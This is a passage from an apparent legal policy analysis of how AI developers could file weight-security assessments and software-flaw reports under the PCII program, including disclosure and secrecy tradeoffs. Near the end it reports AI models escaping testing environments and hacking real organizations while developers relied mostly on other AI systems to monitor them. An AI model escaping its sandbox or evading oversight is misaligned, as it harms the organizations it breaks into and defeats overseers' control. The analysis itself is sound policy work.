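The program's manager could connect these channels to PCII under the existing regulation by appointing designees at the offices developers already use. If a member of the clearinghouse's federal staff became a designee, a developer could report a flaw to that person with an express statement, and the information would be presumed protected at once. The same arrangement could work at the Commerce Department's testing center, CISA's collaborative and the NSA. Each agency outside CISA would normally have to meet the program's conditions first, such as training its staff. The NSA had no plans for a permanent PCII program when GAO asked in 2006, but AI companies were not then sending it reports about the mathematics of encryption.

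Even with designees, the small program office would have to validate ordinary submissions one by one. A categorical inclusion removes that step for an approved class of information. This would suit the clearinghouse, which may receive reports of flaws from AI models faster than people can review them.

The handling rules are a more serious obstacle. The clearinghouse has to give details of a flaw to the company that makes the faulty program, but PCII normally stays with trained officials and approved contractors. Officials can issue warnings, though a software maker may need the full technical report to write a repair. PCII protection could therefore delay urgent repairs. Bureaucracy Times reported that shortly after the June order, CISA gave federal agencies as little as three days to fix the most dangerous flaws. Developers could address this problem by consenting in writing, when they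 submit a flaw, to its disclosure to the software's maker.

Until designees are in place, a developer could submit its report to the program office first and ask it to pass the report to the NSA or the Treasury. That agency's copy would then be PCII. If the developer instead sent the report to the program office and the agency at the same time, the agency's copy would not be PCII, because the agency would have obtained it independently. Going through the program office is slower, so it makes sense for a long review of a developer's defenses but not for a flaw that attackers are already using.

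A categorical inclusion for all "AI security data" would be too broad, because the manager can include only types of CII and much of that data has no clear connection to infrastructure. Unpublished flaws in software that runs power plants, water systems or hospital equipment would be a safer category, whether a person or a model found them. Weight-security assessments would need a more careful definition. The manager could limit them to models that an identified infrastructure operator depends on, and require a statement from that operator with each submission.

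## Two worked submissions: a weight-security assessment and a software vulnerability

Two hypothetical submissions show what an AI developer would get from the program. The first concerns the developer's own security, and the second concerns a flaw in another company's product. In both, the PCII Program Office has validated the submission, so the developer has already shown a connection to critical infrastructure.

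### A report on stolen weights

The developer pays outside testers to try to break in and copy the weights of its best model. Mitch and colleagues list periodic exercises of this kind among the security measures that still lack a detailed standard. The testers succeed using one ordinary engineer's login. In March the developer sends their report to CISA with an express statement, and the program office accepts it because a power company needs the model to balance its grid. The developer closes the gap the testers used but leaves a related one open, because closing it would slow down research. In September thieves copy the weights through the second gap.

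Several people will then want to know what the developer knew in March. CISA's copy of the report is PCII. The developer has its own copy, along with repair requests, login records and engineers' emails. The underlying facts, such as how easily an engineer could reach the weights, are separate from all these documents, and an investigator may be able to prove them with other evidence.

Most of the deciding clauses are in section 673 of title 6, which OpenJurist's *6 USC 131* reproduces under its old number, 133:

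| Who is asking | Deciding clause | CISA's copy | Developer's own records | Underlying facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journalist using FOIA | 673(a)(1)(A) | Exempt | FOIA does not apply | Can report what sources reveal |
| State attorney general | 673(a)(1)(C) for civil suits; (E) for a copy CISA has shared | Criminal cases and infrastructure protection only | Can demand them, but the retained report is disputed | Can prove them with other evidence |
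| Civil plaintiff | 673(a)(1)(C) | No direct use without the developer's consent | Can demand them, but the retained report is disputed | Can prove them with other evidence |
| Congressional committee | 673(a)(1)(D)(ii) | Officials may hand it over | Can request or subpoena them | Can question witnesses |
| Federal prosecutor | 673(a)(1)(D)(i) | May use it | Can subpoena them | Can prove them with any lawful evidence |
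| Export-control agency | 673(a)(1)(D) and section 29.3(b) of the regulation | No collateral regulatory use without two consents | Can use its own legal powers | Can act on what it learns elsewhere |

The journalist might not learn that the report exists, because the Act also protects the submitter's identity. DHS's *Using & Disseminating PCII*, a 2016 web page, told officials to withhold any detail from which someone could easily work out who had submitted information. Its example was a county with only one electric utility. Few companies build frontier models, so CISA might have to refuse to confirm that any AI developer had filed a report. The journalist can still interview the testers or a former engineer, and the Act doesn't stop a newspaper from publishing a copy leaked by someone at the company.

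A state attorney general might suspect that the developer exaggerated its security to customers. If the state brought a consumer-protection suit, the Act's bar on civil use would apply to it as to any other plaintiff. The state could use a copy from CISA in a criminal case, so an office that handles both might have a report that only its prosecutors can use.

The developer's own copy is less clearly protected before a lawsuit begins. Many attorneys general can demand documents from a company while they decide whether to sue. The definition of direct use in the Code of Federal Regulations refers to trials and "pretrial or other discovery", and it is unclear whether that includes a demand made before anyone has sued. The developer might therefore have to hand over its copy even if a judge would later keep it out of the case.

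The power company might also sue, perhaps because someone used the stolen copy to plan an attack on its grid. It could not use CISA's copy of the submission, and courts have not settled whether it could use the developer's. In 2016 DHS told submitters that the copies they kept were "generally" unavailable in civil litigation, which supports the regulation over CISA's guidance that such copies are unprotected.

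But the power company may be able to show without the report that the developer knew about the second gap. An email in which a manager tells an engineer to leave the gap open until the next training run ends would probably be better evidence. The developer did not submit that email to CISA, so the Act does not protect it. The power company's lawyers could also question the manager under oath.

CISA officials may give the report to a congressional committee, though the Act itself does not require them to. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, they must notify the program's manager, but nobody has to tell the developer. The developer's executives might first learn of the disclosure when a member of Congress quotes the report at a hearing.

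A federal prosecutor would most likely use the report against the thieves. The June 2026 executive order in the Federal Register directed the Attorney General to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, which would include a theft using AI agents. The developer would probably welcome the case, though a trial could make parts of its report public. The same clause would let a prosecutor use the report against the developer if, for example, it had lied to investors about its security.

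The outcome is least certain when the agency involved enforces export controls, which restrict transfers of sensitive technology to other countries. The agency might want to penalize the developer for letting the weights reach a foreign government, or to restrict where the developer stores its next model. The regulation forbids "collateral" regulatory use of PCII without consent, and in 2016 DHS went further and ruled out all use of PCII for regulation or rule-making.

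An official could reply that this use is not collateral, because keeping the model away from a hostile government protects the grid that depends on it. That argument is weak support for a penalty, which punishes the developer for a past theft. It is stronger support for new storage rules, which might prevent another. The agency could avoid the dispute by demanding records under its own powers or by acting on what intelligence agencies have learned.

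It might also want to restrict the foreign company that received the weights. The bar on regulatory use would still apply, because it depends on how officials use the report, not on whom they act against. But in that case the developer would have good reason to consent to that use.

### The danger of another copy

While the gaps remained open, the report was close to instructions for stealing the model, and filing it gave spies another place to find it. PCII is unclassified, and under a CISA fact sheet (2024), authorized users may email it to one another and should encrypt the message "if possible". If they can't, they should put a password on the attachment and send the password in a separate email. The password would not help much against an intruder who can read the recipient's mailbox, since both emails would be there.

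CISA adds that users frequently share copies in many forms and asks them to delete copies they no longer need, but the developer cannot check whether they do. The measures that Mitch and colleagues list for protecting weights include formally designating the details of the security system as sensitive. Intruders also got into CISA's systems in January 2024. If several developers filed similar reports, one successful intrusion could reveal weaknesses at all of them.

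The developer's own network may be no safer than CISA's, given the reported results of security reviews at OpenAI and Anthropic, but a second copy still gives an intruder another place to steal the report from. The danger is much smaller once the developer has fixed the weaknesses, because the report then describes ways in that no longer work. Some details would remain useful to a spy, such as the layout of the storage and the names of the people who can access it.

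An oral submission could reduce the risk. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a company can describe its information to the program office orally, then send the written express statement and a document that "memorializes the nature" of what it said. The developer could explain the attack at a meeting and leave the exact steps out of the follow-up document. CISA's analysts would then have less written detail to use, particularly if they wanted to compare the attack with others months later.

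A classified briefing would be safer but harder to arrange. Mitch and colleagues point out that newer AI developers may lack the infrastructure to handle classified information, and that clearance requirements limit who inside the company can use it. An engineer who needs to repair the storage might lack a clearance and so not be told why the repair is needed.

The developer gains most from filing when it needs something only the government can provide, such as intelligence on whether foreign spies know about the gap. Mitch and colleagues list security assessment findings among the information developers could usefully share with the government. But people they interviewed complained that the information the government provides is sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that companies have to deal with too many agencies. So the developer should find out who at CISA will act on the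 report before sending it.

The timing of the filing also matters. In March, a warning from the government might still have persuaded the managers to close the second gap. After the theft, filing would mainly protect any new analysis the developer wrote for the program, not the existing emails and login records, and prosecutors and Congress could still get the analysis. A developer that wants only to keep damaging evidence from customers would gain little by filing, because most of that evidence already exists outside the submission.

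### A flaw in another company's software

In the second hypothetical case, the developer's model examines a program that utilities use to open and close circuit breakers remotely. It finds a flaw that would let an outsider cut off the power. The developer neither wrote nor runs the program. It sends its findings to the PCII Program Office, which validates them.

Only the vendor, the company that makes the software, can repair the flaw for everyone. But CISA restricts PCII to trained government staff and contractors. The vendor sells software to utilities and does no work for the government, so its engineers cannot read the report. The PCII program's emergency procedure does not help them, because according to CISA it lets people see PCII before they finish their training only if they already meet the eligibility requirements.

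Under the same rules, an engineer at a city-owned utility works for a local government and could be eligible to read the report, while an engineer at a private utility with identical software could not.

CISA could give the vendor the report only with the developer's written consent. Without it, CISA would have to write an advisory that conceals the source. An advisory for the vendor alone would not need the senior approval that a public warning does. Deciding how much to include would be difficult, because CISA tells staff to remove anything that could be traced to the submitter and anything "not customarily in the public domain". An employee who followed the second instruction literally could not describe an unpublished flaw.

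The Act is more flexible. When the government issues a warning, it must take "appropriate actions" to protect information that is "not otherwise appropriately in the public domain". This wording should allow CISA to tell a vendor what is wrong with its own product. But a cautious official might leave out how to trigger the flaw, and the vendor's engineers might then spend days trying to reproduce it.

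Consent is a better solution. The developer could give it when it files, or send its own copy directly to the vendor, which the program allows. But once the developer has decided to tell the vendor everything, the PCII submission seems to add little. The vendor's copy would have no PCII protection, and the developer has much less to fear from a lawsuit over a flaw in someone else's product than from one over its own storage.

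The submission could even protect the vendor, which did not ask for protection. Suppose attackers exploit the flaw before the vendor repairs it, and a utility sues the vendor over the resulting blackout. The utility could not use the developer's submission directly without written consent from the developer, which is not a party to the case. The utility could still examine the software or demand the vendor's own records. The developer could also consent, but it might hesitate if the vendor were one of its customers.

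If the developer does file, it should send its own analysis without long extracts of the vendor's code, because of the PCII Program's ownership rule.

### How ordinary disclosure works

Security researchers normally handle such flaws through *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*. The finder tells the vendor privately, either directly or through a coordinator, and the vendor gets time to prepare a fix. The coordinator or the finder then publishes the flaw so that users know to install the fix.

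The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, one of the main coordinators, forwards reports to the affected vendors as soon as practical and includes the finder's name unless the finder objects. It has a 45-day deadline for publication, which it considers tough for a large organization, but it can change the deadline in the wider community's interest. CISA runs its own disclosure program, which covers the industrial control systems that utilities use, according to AFCEA's *CISA’s Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*.

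This process suits the circuit-breaker flaw much better than PCII does. The vendor can get the full report at the start, which PCII rules prevent. Ordinary disclosure also ends with publication, whereas PCII protection normally has no end date.

The developer does not need PCII to hide its identity from the vendor. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* accepts a pseudonym and has a box for comments that the center will not share with vendors or publish. According to the form, CISA would require all vulnerability reports to go through a new platform, VINCE-NT, from November 17, 2026. A developer that expects CISA to coordinate the repair should use that platform, whether or not it also files with the PCII program.

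AI developers with many flaws to report can also use Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that the June executive order created. The law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) explains that Gold Eagle checks AI-generated reports, removes duplicates and passes flaws to vendors through VINCE, an existing disclosure platform. It supplements ordinary disclosure programs. The law firm Steptoe adds that reported flaws and suggested repairs eventually become public on VINCE.

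The legal protection for these reports is less settled than the process. When the White House launched Gold Eagle in July, it had not explained how the clearinghouse would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). The Record reported that a senior official said the 2015 information-sharing act made Gold Eagle possible. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, which does not mention PCII, advises companies to rely first on that act, and on contract terms or government policies if the act expires or does not cover their activities.

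If Congress lets the 2015 act expire on December 11, PCII will look more attractive by comparison, but it will still keep the report from the vendor. For a flaw the vendor can fix, the developer should use ordinary disclosure and negotiate any confidentiality terms it needs.

Filing makes more sense for information that should not become public along with the flaw. For example, the developer might work out which utilities run the faulty program and how many of them an attacker would have to hit at once to black out a region. The vendor does not need this analysis to write a patch, but CISA could use it to decide which utilities to help first. The analysis would remain dangerous until every affected utility had installed the patch.

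A flaw that nobody can repair quickly is another good candidate. The vendor might have gone out of business, or the repair might require utilities to replace equipment over several years. Publishing the details would help attackers for much longer than usual, but utilities would still need a warning. The developer could file the technical details as PCII and work with CISA on an advisory that recommends precautions, such as disconnecting the affected equipment from the internet.

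### Hiding failures and warning early

Critics of the Act warned from the start that companies would use it to hide their misconduct. The Center for Effective Government complained that protected information would stay out of civil court even if it clearly showed that a company had broken the law or was liable for a disaster. An AI developer could try to use the program this way after a safety failure.

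Such failures have already happened. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies escaped from testing environments and hacked real organizations. Many of the companies' researchers thought there might have been hundreds or thousands of similar escapes. If a model broke into a hospital's network, the developer's analysis of the incident could be CII, because it would concern an attack on critical infrastructure. The developer could submit the analysis and disclose in it, in confidence, that nobody had been watching the test.

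The objection is stronger for AI than for many older industries. People near a chemical plant may notice a leak and test the water themselves, but a hospital may not notice a model in its network, or may notice it and be unable to tell where it came from. The best evidence is probably in the developer's own test records. CyberScoop reports that the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that developers relied almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor these tests. Outsiders therefore depend heavily on what developers choose to reveal.

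The Act limits how much a developer could hide. Many safety failures, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice, have nothing to do with infrastructure, and the program office should reject reports about them. The hospital could sue using its own network records and demand the original test records, which the developer did not create for the program. Filing with CISA would not excuse the developer from reporting the incident under state law. Prosecutors could use the submission to investigate a possible crime, though they might not find one, because federal computer-crime law generally applies to people who act knowingly or intentionally.

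These limits protect people who already know that something has happened. They are less useful to a hospital that has not discovered the break-in, because it does not know whom to sue or what records to demand. CISA could warn the hospital without the developer's consent, but it would have to take steps to conceal the source, which the hospital would need to know to sue. This is the most serious version of the secrecy objection, and the CII Act does not adequately address it. Public incident reports would help more than changes to the PCII program, because victims would learn from them that there was something to look for.

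However, early warnings are valuable, and companies may not give them without protection. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI developers report dangerous abilities to a government coordinator, which would pass the reports to agencies that could prepare defenses. In one hypothetical scenario, a developer discovers before release that a model is good at cyberattacks, and works with the government to use that ability to defend infrastructure first. O'Brien and colleagues also warn that companies might report too little if they feared that legal protections would not cover some reports.

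That is a good reason to protect warnings about infrastructure, but it supports a shorter period of secrecy than PCII provides. O'Brien and colleagues modeled their proposal loosely on coordinated vulnerability disclosure and wanted defenders to have as much time as possible before the information became public. A PCII submission can stay secret indefinitely, long after the hospital has repaired its network and the developer has retired the model. O'Brien and colleagues also recommended stronger mandatory reporting alongside voluntary reporting.

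As another check on developers, CISA, the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's testing center urged AI companies in October 2026 to let independent auditors assess their controls, according to CyberScoop. The guidance is voluntary, and a developer could still file an auditor's unpublished report as PCII. But the developer could also agree in advance to let the auditor publish a summary, because the Act does not restrict what a submitter does with its own information. The developer would then have its confidential exchange with CISA, and the hospital might find out what happened.
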